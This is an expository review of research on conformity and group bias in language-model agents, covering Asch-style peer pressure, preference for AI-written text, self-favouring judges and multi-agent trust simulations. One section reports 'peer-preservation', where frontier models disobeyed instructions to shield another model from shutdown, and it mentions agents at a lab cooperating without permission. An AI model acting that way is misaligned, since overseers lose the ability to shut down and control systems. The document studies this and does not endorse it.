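Agents that copy how others divide points may also copy what others say is true. Copied answers are easier to judge than copied ways of dividing points, because a model that abandons a correct answer for its group's wrong one has made a mistake. Most of the experiments adapt a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch developed in the 1950s.

### Conformity in people

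Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, recount that people working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. But when Asch instructed everyone who answered before a participant to give the same wrong answer, 76% of participants went along with it at least once. Some said afterwards that they had not wanted to look foolish. Others had concluded that so many people could not be wrong. Psychologists call the first motive normative influence and the second informational influence.

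*Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) added groups to the experiment. The participants were psychology students, and three confederates posed either as fellow psychology students or as students of ancient history. The confederates gave a wrong answer on nine trials. Group membership mattered mainly when participants answered aloud. According to the teaching summary *Abrams et al (1990)*, participants who did so adopted the wrong answer 5.23 times out of nine (58%) when it came from their own group and 0.75 times (8%) when it came from the other. Participants who answered privately in writing conformed 33% and 26% of the time respectively, a difference that was not significant.

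### Seven peers and a label

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They used nine multiple-choice tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's task with lines made of equals signs. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new conversation, below scripted answers from seven "participants" who had all chosen the same wrong option. Each scripted answer was a single letter with no argument. The researchers measured conformity as the share of trials in which the model switched to the wrong option.

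One sentence in the prompt told the model which group it belonged to, and a label beside each answer gave the participant's group. There were three versions:

- In the colour version, the model belonged to Group Blue and the others to Blue or Green.
- In the AI–human version, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant, and the others were AI assistants or human participants.
- In the model-family version, a Llama model, for example, saw answers from Llama models or from GPT models.

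Without any labels, the models conformed in 13.3% of trials. With labels, they conformed more to their own group and less to the other:

| Type of group | Own group gives the wrong answer | Other group gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average of the three | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| People answering aloud | 58% | 8% |

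Soffer and colleagues give 32% as the human conformity rate without groups, but this is the average across Abrams's four conditions, all of which involved groups. The comparison still holds because Asch's participants, who had no group labels, conformed at about the same rate.

The gap between groups is 9 percentage points for the models, 50 for people answering aloud, and 7 for people answering privately. People answering privately may be the better comparison, because nothing in the prompt suggests that the other participants will see the model's answer. On that comparison, labels influence models about as much as they influence people.

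The difference between the two groups is statistically solid for all three types of label, and swapping the colours did not change the results. It is harder to say how much of the difference is favouritism towards the model's own group and how much is a discount on the other, because both depend on the 13.3% figure. The increase for the model's own group is small, and for model families it could be due to chance. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, is responsible for that, because it conformed in 40.8% of trials without labels and less often with any label. Soffer and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for the many comparisons they made.

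The models did not significantly discount human majorities, which they followed in 11.8% of trials. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have led the models to give weight to human input, or that the models may have treated the unlabelled participants in a "study" as human, which would make the human-labelled and unlabelled conditions nearly the same. If the second explanation is right, the lack of a discount doesn't show that the models give human answers special weight. Either way, the models followed AI majorities 5.6 percentage points more often than human ones.

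### An ally who makes things worse

Asch found that a single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues tested this by having one of the seven participants answer correctly. Without labels, average conformity hardly changed (14.1%, compared with 13.3%). The four largest models conformed slightly less, while five of the smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium-sized models mostly kept following the wrong answer until the participants who gave it had almost lost their majority, so they seemed to respond to how many participants gave each answer.

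With labels, the effect depended on which group the ally came from:

| Group giving the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When six Blue participants were wrong and one Green participant was right, a Blue model was more likely to give the wrong answer than when nobody disagreed. The same happened when the only participant who was right was a human among AI assistants, though the increase was smaller (from 17.4% to 20.0%).

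An ally showed Asch's participants that they could disagree with the majority, and confirmed what they saw. A model in this experiment seems to treat the ally's label as information about the answer. If only a Green participant chose B, B becomes the Green answer and C the Blue one, and the Blue model moves towards C. The same reasoning explains why a Blue ally helps against a Green majority. However, Asch's allies had no group labels, so his result does not show how people would respond to a correct outsider.

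### Reasoning and safety credentials

All these results come from models that had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning first, conformity without labels fell by half, to 6.7%. It was 8.1% when the model's own group was wrong and 5.6% when the other group was. These two figures differ significantly (p = 0.001), so reasoning reduced the gap from 9.1 points to 2.4 but did not close it. The gap remained significant for colours and model families, but not between AI and human majorities. The researchers nonetheless conclude that reasoning neutralises the group effects, because neither 8.1% nor 5.6% differs significantly from 6.7%.

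Reasoning also stopped most of the harm from allies. A human who correctly disagreed with an AI majority now reduced conformity from 8.1% to 6.9%. When the majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group still reduced conformity, from 5.6% to 3.9%.

The researchers then replaced the group labels with safety credentials. They described participants as safety-audited or unaudited in one version, and as safety-aligned or unaligned in another. They told the model that it had the credential, that it lacked it, or nothing about its own status. These are the averages for the two versions, without allies:

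| What the model is told about itself | Majority with the credential | Majority without it |
|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The middle row shows the effect of the credential alone, since a model told nothing about its own status has no group. That effect is 13.4 points, larger than the effect of any group label. A model without the credential followed other uncredentialed participants almost twice as often as a model told nothing did, which shows that membership also matters. But it followed credentialed participants even more often, so the credential had a stronger effect than shared membership.

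Conformity in the study was highest, at 35.8%, when a credentialed model saw a credentialed majority give the wrong answer and one participant without the credential give the right one. Anyone who can write the labels could exploit this, because the model cannot check them. Soffer and colleagues recommend having each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's.

### Groups based on similar personas

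In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) defined groups by how similar their personas were. They gave each agent a persona from a public collection, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values evidence. A language model then wrote six other personas, whose similarity to the first ranged from 0 ("completely unrelated") to 1 ("almost same"). Personas with a similarity of 0.6 or more counted as the in-group and the rest as the out-group.

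The agent answered a multiple-choice question alone, then saw it again with the opinions of one similar and one dissimilar peer. Lei and colleagues introduced misinformation by having a peer state a wrong answer as its belief, without giving a reason. In the main test, the two peers gave different wrong answers. Bias was measured only on questions the agent had answered correctly alone, as the share of cases in which it adopted the similar peer's answer minus the share in which it adopted the dissimilar peer's.

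Bias generally grew with the difference in similarity between the two peers. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the bias was between 0 and 4.3 points when the peers differed least. When they differed most, it was 20.8 points for GPT-4o, 20.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 35.5 for Qwen3-8B. Hiding the personas brought the bias close to zero.

The effect was much smaller when the agent heard from only one peer. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer 38.3% of the time and a dissimilar peer's 30.8% of the time. Across all models and single-peer tests, the difference was 2 to 12 percentage points. So hearing a wrong answer from any peer accounted for most of the effect on the agent's answers, and similarity mattered most when the agent had to choose between two peers.

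Lei and colleagues also let one of the peers be right. These are the agents' scores on MMLU-Pro when the peers differed most:

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

Correct answers from dissimilar peers barely helped GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, although they did help Qwen3-8B. Soffer and colleagues had tested only majorities that were wrong, so ignoring the other group improved a model's score. In this experiment, ignoring dissimilar peers made agents miss correct answers.

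The researchers tested three remedies on GPT-4o, all of which work by changing the prompt:

- An identity-blind instruction told the agent not to let a shared background influence its judgement of the facts.
- Structured counterfactual reasoning had the agent list reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, before deciding.
- A "heterogeneous perspective ensemble" had it imagine the views of a logician and a sceptic, then weigh them with the others.

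All three reduced the bias substantially. The identity-blind instruction worked best, although it was the simplest, and the imaginary advisers worked least well. A smaller bias is not necessarily an improvement, because an agent that ignored both peers would have no bias by this measure but would also lose the benefit of their correct answers.

### Whether trusting similar sources is reasonable

It can be rational to abandon a correct answer. Suppose that a question has four options, that each peer is independently right with probability a, and that a peer who is wrong picks one of the other three options at random. The model thinks the answer is B, and a peer says C. That peer would say C with probability a if C were right, and with probability (1 − a)/3 if B were right. The peer's answer therefore multiplies the odds of C against B by

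3a/(1 − a)

If peers are right half the time, the formula gives 3, and seven peers multiply the odds by 3⁷ = 2,187. Even a model that initially considered B a thousand times as likely as C should then switch to C. If peers are only guessing, a is 1/4 and the formula gives 1, so the model should ignore them.

A group label should therefore matter only if it gives information about a, or about whether the peers reached their answers independently. Colours assigned without explanation give no information about either, yet in the study by Soffer and colleagues they produced a larger gap than the AI–human or model-family labels did. This is the best evidence that the models were not simply weighing reliability. The model-family result is also hard to defend as inference. A small Llama model has little basis for rating other Llama models above GPT models in knowledge of science. Models from one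 family also probably make similar mistakes, so answers from seven of them should count for less than seven independent answers.

The models can still be defended on the grounds that prompts seldom include information for no reason, so a model may treat the colours as relevant because somebody mentioned them. That would be an inference about the experimenter, not the peers. Tajfel's original experiments drew a similar objection. To help test this explanation, the researchers could label the participants Blue and Green without assigning the model to either group, as they did with the safety credentials.

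The known correct answers show only that the labels changed how often models made mistakes on questions they could solve. Switching was not necessarily irrational, because the model began a new conversation each time and had no information that its earlier answer had been right.

The personas in *Truth or Tribe* are weaker evidence of irrational bias. In one example prompt, the software engineer hears from a data scientist who thinks systematically and an artist who prefers intuition. On a technical question, the data scientist is a sensible choice whatever the listener's profession. Using many personas reduces this problem, since the data scientist will be the dissimilar peer for an agent playing an artist. A more basic problem is that the prompt has the model act as a particular person. If the model is predicting what that person would answer, the opinion of someone almost identical is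 excellent evidence. This may also be why the identity-blind instruction worked so well, since it required the agent to be objective about facts even while playing the persona.

Other experiments suggest that models give weight to expertise, whether the source is human or AI. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that nine friends, nine human experts or nine other language models all gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On a reading-comprehension test, the models followed wrong answers from experts 36.5% of the time and wrong answers from other language models 16.0% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as language models. When one expert and one language model disagreed, 81% to 95% of the changes in the models' answers were towards the expert's, depending on the test. A general preference for AI sources would not produce this pattern. The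 human participants in the study by Soffer and colleagues had no stated expertise, which may be why they had less influence than AI assistants.

Language models do not always use evidence of reliability well. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models from 2024 how much they trusted human experts and algorithms at various tasks. All eight rated human experts higher on average. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the expert and the algorithm were each the more accurate source in half the trials. The models still bet on the algorithm more often than on the expert, in about 70% of trials when the task was to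 predict students' performance. Their preference thus reversed with the form of the question, and it affected their bets even when they had a clear record of each source's accuracy.

Uncertainty also makes models more open to influence. Lei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 57 academic subjects and found that its bias towards similar peers was stronger in subjects where its unaided accuracy was lower (r = −0.70). They interpret this as the model relying on identity when a question is hard. It is reasonable to rely more on others when unsure, but that alone does not justify preferring similar peers. Part of the correlation may also be an arithmetic effect, because a model that rarely adopts any peer's wrong answer cannot show a large difference between peers.

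The models in the studies by Soffer and Lei are well behind the current frontier. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but without group labels. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it treated as suitable. It then chose between words after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the one it was less likely to choose. With ten participants, the models chose that word 49 percentage points more often if they had regularly used it before, 30 points more often if it was a close synonym they had never used, and no more often if its meaning was very different. If group labels affect these models too, the effect is likely to be largest on questions where a model already treats more than one answer as plausible.

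## Whether AI systems favour other AI systems over humans

Language models followed wrong answers labelled as coming from AI assistants slightly more often than wrong answers labelled as coming from people. Outside experiments there is often no label, and a model comparing two job applications or advertisements may prefer the AI-written one because of its style. This preference benefits anyone who uses a chatbot to write an application, so it is not in-group favouritism, which would mean favouring an AI agent even if a person had written its application.

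### Advertisements, abstracts and film summaries

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models prefer things that an AI has described. They collected descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, all written by people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote their own versions. For products, the models worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the original description. For papers, they received everything except the abstract and had to keep roughly to the original abstract's length. For films, they received only the title and year.

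The same five models then did the choosing. Each saw a human-written and an AI-written description of the same item and recommended one product, paper or film. Nothing in the prompt identified the authors. Every pair appeared in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made similar choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each side chose the AI version:

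| Items | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Language models may prefer AI-written text because it is better, so Laurito and colleagues treat the rate at which humans prefer it as the most that quality can explain, and count only the excess as bias. This excess is 53 percentage points for GPT-4's product descriptions and 12 for its film summaries. There is no excess for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

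Six judges per category is a very small sample, as the researchers acknowledge. People chose the AI product descriptions well under half the time, so their choices are not a neutral baseline, and part of the gap may come from their taste for human writing. The film summaries may have differed in content as well as style, since the models had to write them from memory.

A model's tendency to choose the first option can also hide a preference, even when every pair appears in both orders. Suppose that a model picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. Because the AI text comes first in half the cases, the model will choose it in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of all cases, which looks like a weak preference.

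Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which AI prose leads a model to rate whatever it describes more highly. They also raise the possibility that models respond to signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, which human writing sometimes contains and AI writing mostly lacks. A model with ordinary social prejudices could therefore mark down some of the human texts and appear to favour AI. In either case, people who cannot pay for a good writing assistant would be at a disadvantage wherever models screen applications or offers.

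### A shared taste or a preference for one's own text

Because the same five models wrote and chose, the data can also show whether each model preferred its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the public data and fitted the equation

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j]

plus an error term. Here yᵢⱼ is how often model j chose model i's text over the human one, μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how much all the models liked model i's writing, and bⱼ is how much model j leaned towards AI text in general. The last term, γ, applies only when a model judges its own writing.

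For products, models chose their own text over human-written text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, so γ is 1.3 points. Across all three kinds of item, it is 1.9 points. To test whether this could be due to chance, Żatuchin recalculated γ for all 120 ways of pairing the five writers with the five choosers. Seventeen gave a value at least as large as the true pairing, so p = 0.14. The design had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

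The preference for AI text over human text was far larger, and all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in whether models have the same preferences. But the underlying counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Other experiments have found models favouring their own text. In the best-known, reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge pairs of summaries. All three favoured their own summaries over those by the other models and, more strongly, over those by people. This matters in AI development because companies often use a model to grade both its own answers and those of other models.

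Such favouritism could also matter in hiring. A working paper by Jiannan Xu suggests that a model screening job candidates may favour résumés it wrote itself over those written by people or by competing models, according to *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, an announcement from the research institute TRAILS.

### Recognition, familiarity or quality

Models might favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed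 the same relationship.

The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary labelled with their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set. The researchers note that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. Recognition is also unlikely to be a general cause, because two later studies cited by Żatuchin, by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, found that ten models had no consistent ability to recognise their own output.

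A simpler explanation is familiarity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gave the successive words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/10, the text has a perplexity of 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it tends to write words to which it assigns high probability. Żatuchin reports that Wataoka and colleagues found that models give higher scores to low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it.

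Familiarity could also explain why the models in the study by Laurito and colleagues shared a preference for AI-written descriptions. Developers train their models on much the same web text and then teach them a similar helpful manner, so one model's prose is probably predictable to another. The preference would then resemble that of Köster's red and blue agents, which chose partners of their own colour because they had more practice with them. It would not require imitation of human loyalties or a strategic advantage. Nobody has yet shown that predictability accounts for the choices in Laurito's data, though. A direct test would compare human and AI descriptions that are equally predictable.

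Some of the apparent self-preference is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates cases where a model rightly prefers its own answer from cases where its own answer is worse. Capable models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when a strong model was wrong, it favoured its own answer more than a weaker model did. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias.

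A model may also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by comparing a model's votes when it judges its own answers with its votes when it judges another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier research remained statistically significant.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording between models. Each of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose 20 items for a story from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences about its events, characters, setting and style. The models' habits of selection were still recognisable enough for a simple classifier to name the right model about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance.

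The ten models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but nearly every other model also rated them highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two models whose scores varied too little, with at least 81% of them on two neighbouring values. The remaining preference was 0.003 points, so the models had no detectable preference for their own work when it did not differ in style or quality.

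### What a label adds

Chae and colleagues next told the models whose work they were judging, but half of the labels were false. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 4.9 on average and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of who had actually made them. All ten models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, so a label alone can produce a bias that the work itself did not.

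This experiment distinguishes a model from all other models, and its results do not support the idea that AI systems favour one another. Most of the judges gave the same selection a lower score when it was labelled "another language model" than when it had no label. The experiment did not include a "human" label for comparison.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did compare AI and human labels. They used passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. GPT-4 wrote its own versions in 30 of the styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of two passages better fitted a given style, such as Cockney or a dream. Some saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw labels that Haverals and Martin had swapped. These are the percentages that chose GPT-4's passage:

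| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7, in both cases towards the passage labelled as human. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect on the models, so Queneau's fame does not explain the result. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's writing as well as their own, and the labels again shifted their choices towards text labelled as human, by 25.8 points.

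Models can prefer AI prose when they see only the text, but rate it lower when it is labelled as AI-written. Haverals and Martin think the models absorbed a common human prejudice against machine creativity, partly through the human ratings that developers use in training. Many experiments have found this prejudice in people, who rate the same article, painting or piece of music lower when they believe a machine made it. This fits the imitation explanation well, although the models showed a stronger bias than people do.

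The 49.4% in the first column also limits what we can conclude from Laurito's study. Without labels, the models had no preference for GPT-4's passages over Queneau's. The difference between the two results may come from the task, since judging whether a passage fits a style is different from choosing what to buy. Queneau, a celebrated author, is also a stronger competitor than an online seller. But the result still shows that models don't prefer AI text in every setting.

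The effect of an "AI" label seems to depend on the subject. The label counted against a literary passage but made an answer slightly more persuasive in Soffer's multiple-choice questions. People often think computers are knowledgeable but lack artistic talent, and models that learned their attitudes from human writing could show the same pattern. If the models favoured AI in general, the label would have helped in both cases.

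### Sharing points with humans

These studies measure how models judge work. Wang and colleagues measured how agents treat members of another group, which is closer to Tajfel's question. Their agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of AI agents. In a second version, all 64 agents belonged to one group, and the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human.

Each decision was a choice among 13 columns. Column 7 was close to an even split, and lower numbers were better for the agent's own group when the recipients came from different groups. The table gives the average column, with the two kinds of same-group decision combined:

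| Outsider's loss for each point the group member gains | Other group is AI: different groups | Other group is AI: same group | Other group is human: different groups | Other group is human: same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points | 4.67 | 6.75 | 6.73 | 6.78 |
| One point | 4.17 | 6.86 | 6.72 | 6.91 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.63 | 6.95 | 7.00 |

In the middle row, the agents chose roughly column 4 (15 points to the group member and 9 to the outsider) when the outsider was another agent, and roughly column 7 (12 points each) when the outsider was human. Favouritism among agents was stronger when it took less from the outsider, and it grew as the agents made more decisions. With humans in the other group, no difference was significant at any exchange rate.

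This is evidence against a simple division into AI and human camps. The boundary between the two groups was arbitrary in the first version and real in the second. Agents that regarded AI as their own side should therefore have discriminated against humans at least as much as they had against the arbitrary out-group, but they stopped discriminating.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents have a general habit of favouring their own group, which a separate norm of treating people fairly restrains. In their account, the norm depends on the agent believing that the other group is human. When agents came to believe that it was not, or were unsure whether it was, they favoured their own group again.

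The title *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* is therefore easy to misread. An agent that discriminates because it doubts that its counterpart is human is treating the counterpart like any other outside agent, and these results show no sign of hostility to humans as such. A real person can still be mistaken for an agent and discriminated against, because an agent that deals with strangers online will often have no way to check whether they are human.

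It is less certain that a norm of fairness to humans explains the change. Developers train models to treat users well, and a prompt that contrasts AI agents with humans may look like a test of that training. The agents had no points of their own at stake, and no real people received any. Chen's experiments showed that changing a few words of the prompt can greatly change favouritism in decisions where the decider has nothing to lose.

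### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model, although nobody had asked them to protect it. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, says in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that the name "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and does not imply a motive. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the team as suggesting that the cause could be patterns learned from human data, a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

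Of these explanations, only solidarity would count as favouritism towards AI, and it predicts that models protect AI colleagues more than human ones. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on LessWrong, tested this on four models by replacing the AI colleague with a human employee who might be fired. The models protected the human about as much as the AI. With about 50 runs per condition, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, and the replication did not investigate why the models behaved as they did. Still, the result removes the main reason for thinking the behaviour has anything to do with AI as a group.

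An aversion to harm fits this result better, because it would apply to both people and models. Some Claude models openly refused the task, giving the reason that shutting down the other model would be unethical. An aversion to harm also explains why models protected even colleagues that had been uncooperative. It does not explain why they protected cooperative colleagues more, since shutdown would presumably harm both equally. Models may have been returning past favours or judged that a helpful colleague deserved better treatment. Chen's agents were likewise more generous to individuals who had been generous to them.

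Human writing could be the source of all these tendencies. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect models trained on human data to be protective, because people are "protective by default". In stories about loyal colleagues, the hero usually stands by a friend and seldom by someone who has been unhelpful, which would explain the effect of past cooperation. But this explanation is hard to refute, because human writing also contains many employees who follow orders and managers who dismiss people. If the models had simply obeyed, that could have been attributed to human writing too.

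The scenario itself may also have prompted the behaviour. An experiment that introduces a colleague, describes a history of working together and then puts the colleague in danger resembles the opening of a story, which a language model may continue. Some critics cited by Axios think that the models recognised the situation as a simulation. Dawn Song, who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting anyone, and that the models learned about the relationship from documents they read during the task. The models were therefore not obeying an instruction, but they could still have been role-playing, because the documents supplied the characters and their history.

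A plainer scenario would help distinguish role-play from an aversion to harm. If the model learned only that another system would be shut down, with no shared past or described relationship, it would have little story to continue, but the supposed harm would be the same. Evidence from ordinary use would also help, because nobody writes those situations to test a model. In a real incident in July 2026, agents at OpenAI helped one another without permission, so unauthorised cooperation among models does not always require a scenario written by a researcher.

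## Repeated interaction in populations of language-model agents

Agents that work together may treat one another slightly unequally hundreds of times, and each encounter can influence the next. Most experiments with language models stop after one decision or, like Chen's, after about ten rounds. In May 2026, Lee ran a longer simulation to see how a small bias develops over many encounters.

### Five hundred turns

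Each simulation had 20 agents running on the same model, ten in a group called Kappa and ten in a group called Tilon. On every turn, one agent met a random partner and chose one of six actions. The action changed how much the agent trusted its partner, on a scale from 0 to 1 that started at 0.5:

- Cooperating added 0.20, a compliment 0.15 and an offer of alliance 0.10.
- A neutral acknowledgement changed nothing.
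- Gossip took away 0.05 and criticism 0.15.

The partner's trust in the agent changed by the same amount, except after gossip. Before choosing, agents saw their own trust scores and a summary of past events. Their general instructions did not mention groups.

Lee compared three conditions: partners' group labels were hidden, labels were visible, or labels were visible and each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. Lee ran each condition 20 times on each of six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows how much more agents trusted their own group than the other at the end. The last column shows how much more trust an average action added when the partner belonged to the agent's own group.

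| Model | Trust gap, labels hidden | Trust gap, labels visible | Trust gap, visible and scarce | Difference per action, labels visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Falcon 3 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| Mistral NeMo | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| OLMo 2 | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.011 |

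All six models favoured their own group only when they could see the labels. Lee hid the labels from the start, so these agents, unlike Chen's, had no labelled history from which to recognise individuals.

In one run, a Qwen3 agent from the Kappa group met a Tilon agent and then another Kappa agent. Its trust in each was 0.50, but it greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the Kappa agent. Most of the bias took this form, with agents giving outsiders neutral acknowledgements more often and compliments less often. They rarely criticised or gossiped about anyone.

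A simple count of actions does not reveal the bias, because extra compliments to group members offset the missing ones to outsiders. Llama complimented its partner on about 85% of turns. The rate was 11.9 points higher for group members, which works out at about 91% for members and 79% for outsiders. Yet making the labels visible changed the overall share of each action by at most 0.6 points. Lee concludes that standard audits of action logs would miss the discrimination. This is true of logs that record only what agents did, but if the log also records the recipients, an auditor can sort the actions by group, as Lee did. Bias is harder to find when it follows a grouping that nobody thought to check, such as the company that built each agent.

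The hidden-label condition also provides the neutral baseline that many studies of group bias lack. Average trust among Falcon agents was 0.671 when labels were hidden. With labels visible, it was 0.670 within groups and 0.624 between them. Showing the labels therefore made these agents less friendly to the other group without making them friendlier to their own. By the definition used here, this is out-group hostility, although the agents withheld friendliness rather than attacking. Experiments on human cooperation have mostly found the opposite pattern.

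Scarcity did not increase the trust gap in any model. Social psychologists have often found that competition for resources makes groups more hostile, but Lee's agents had separate budgets, so they were not competing. The budget limits also blocked some of the actions through which agents could show favouritism.

### Whether the bias compounds

The trust gap widened throughout the 500 turns, and Lee expects longer deployments to produce greater divergence. But trust is a running total, so the gap would widen at first even if the agents' favouritism never changed. Showing that the bias reinforces itself would require evidence that the difference per action grew during the run, and Lee reports only the average difference.

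Five hundred turns is also a short run for 20 agents. Each acted about 25 times, and each of the 190 possible pairs met 2.6 times on average. Under Lee's rules, a much longer run should eventually close the trust gap between group members and outsiders, because trust cannot rise above 1 and almost nothing the agents did reduced it. Group members would reach the maximum first, but outsiders also received many compliments and would catch up.

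Only Qwen3 and Falcon agents formed trust networks that clearly clustered by group. Lee linked two agents if their average trust in each other was at least 0.6, then scored how strongly links clustered within groups. Random links would score about −0.05, because an agent has nine possible partners in its own group and ten in the other. Qwen3 scored 0.093 and Falcon 0.083, while the other four models scored between −0.042 and −0.006.

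Lee ran further simulations to find out what triggers the bias. In the main experiment, agents saw a group label beside every name in their list of trust scores. When they saw only their own label and their current partner's, the bias fell to between 34% and 80% of its original size, depending on the model. When the instructions described the groups as competitors, the trust gap shrank in four of the six models. Lee takes this as evidence that the agents were not simply complying with a hint in the prompt. However, three of those four models gave compliments on 98% to 99% of turns under the competitive instructions, so they could hardly treat the groups differently.

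The models' stated reasons offer some support for imitation. When labels were visible, 7% to 31% of the reasons named a group. One Qwen3 agent explained a neutral response by saying that the two agents came from "rival groups", although the main prompt did not describe the groups as rivals. The model probably learned from human text to associate two named groups with rivalry, though a stated reason may not have determined the choice.

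### Agreement, trust and four kinds of society

Trust almost never fell in Lee's simulation. Caticha and colleagues studied agents that can come to distrust each other and also learn opinions from each other. These agents are simple simulated learners, not language models, so the researchers could run millions of encounters.

Each agent has opinions on a set of yes-or-no issues and an estimate of how reliable every other agent is. At each step, a random speaker states its opinion on one issue to a random listener. Let a be the probability, in the listener's view, that the statement is right, and d the probability that the speaker is unreliable and reports the wrong answer. The listener then expects to hear this statement with probability

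Z = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

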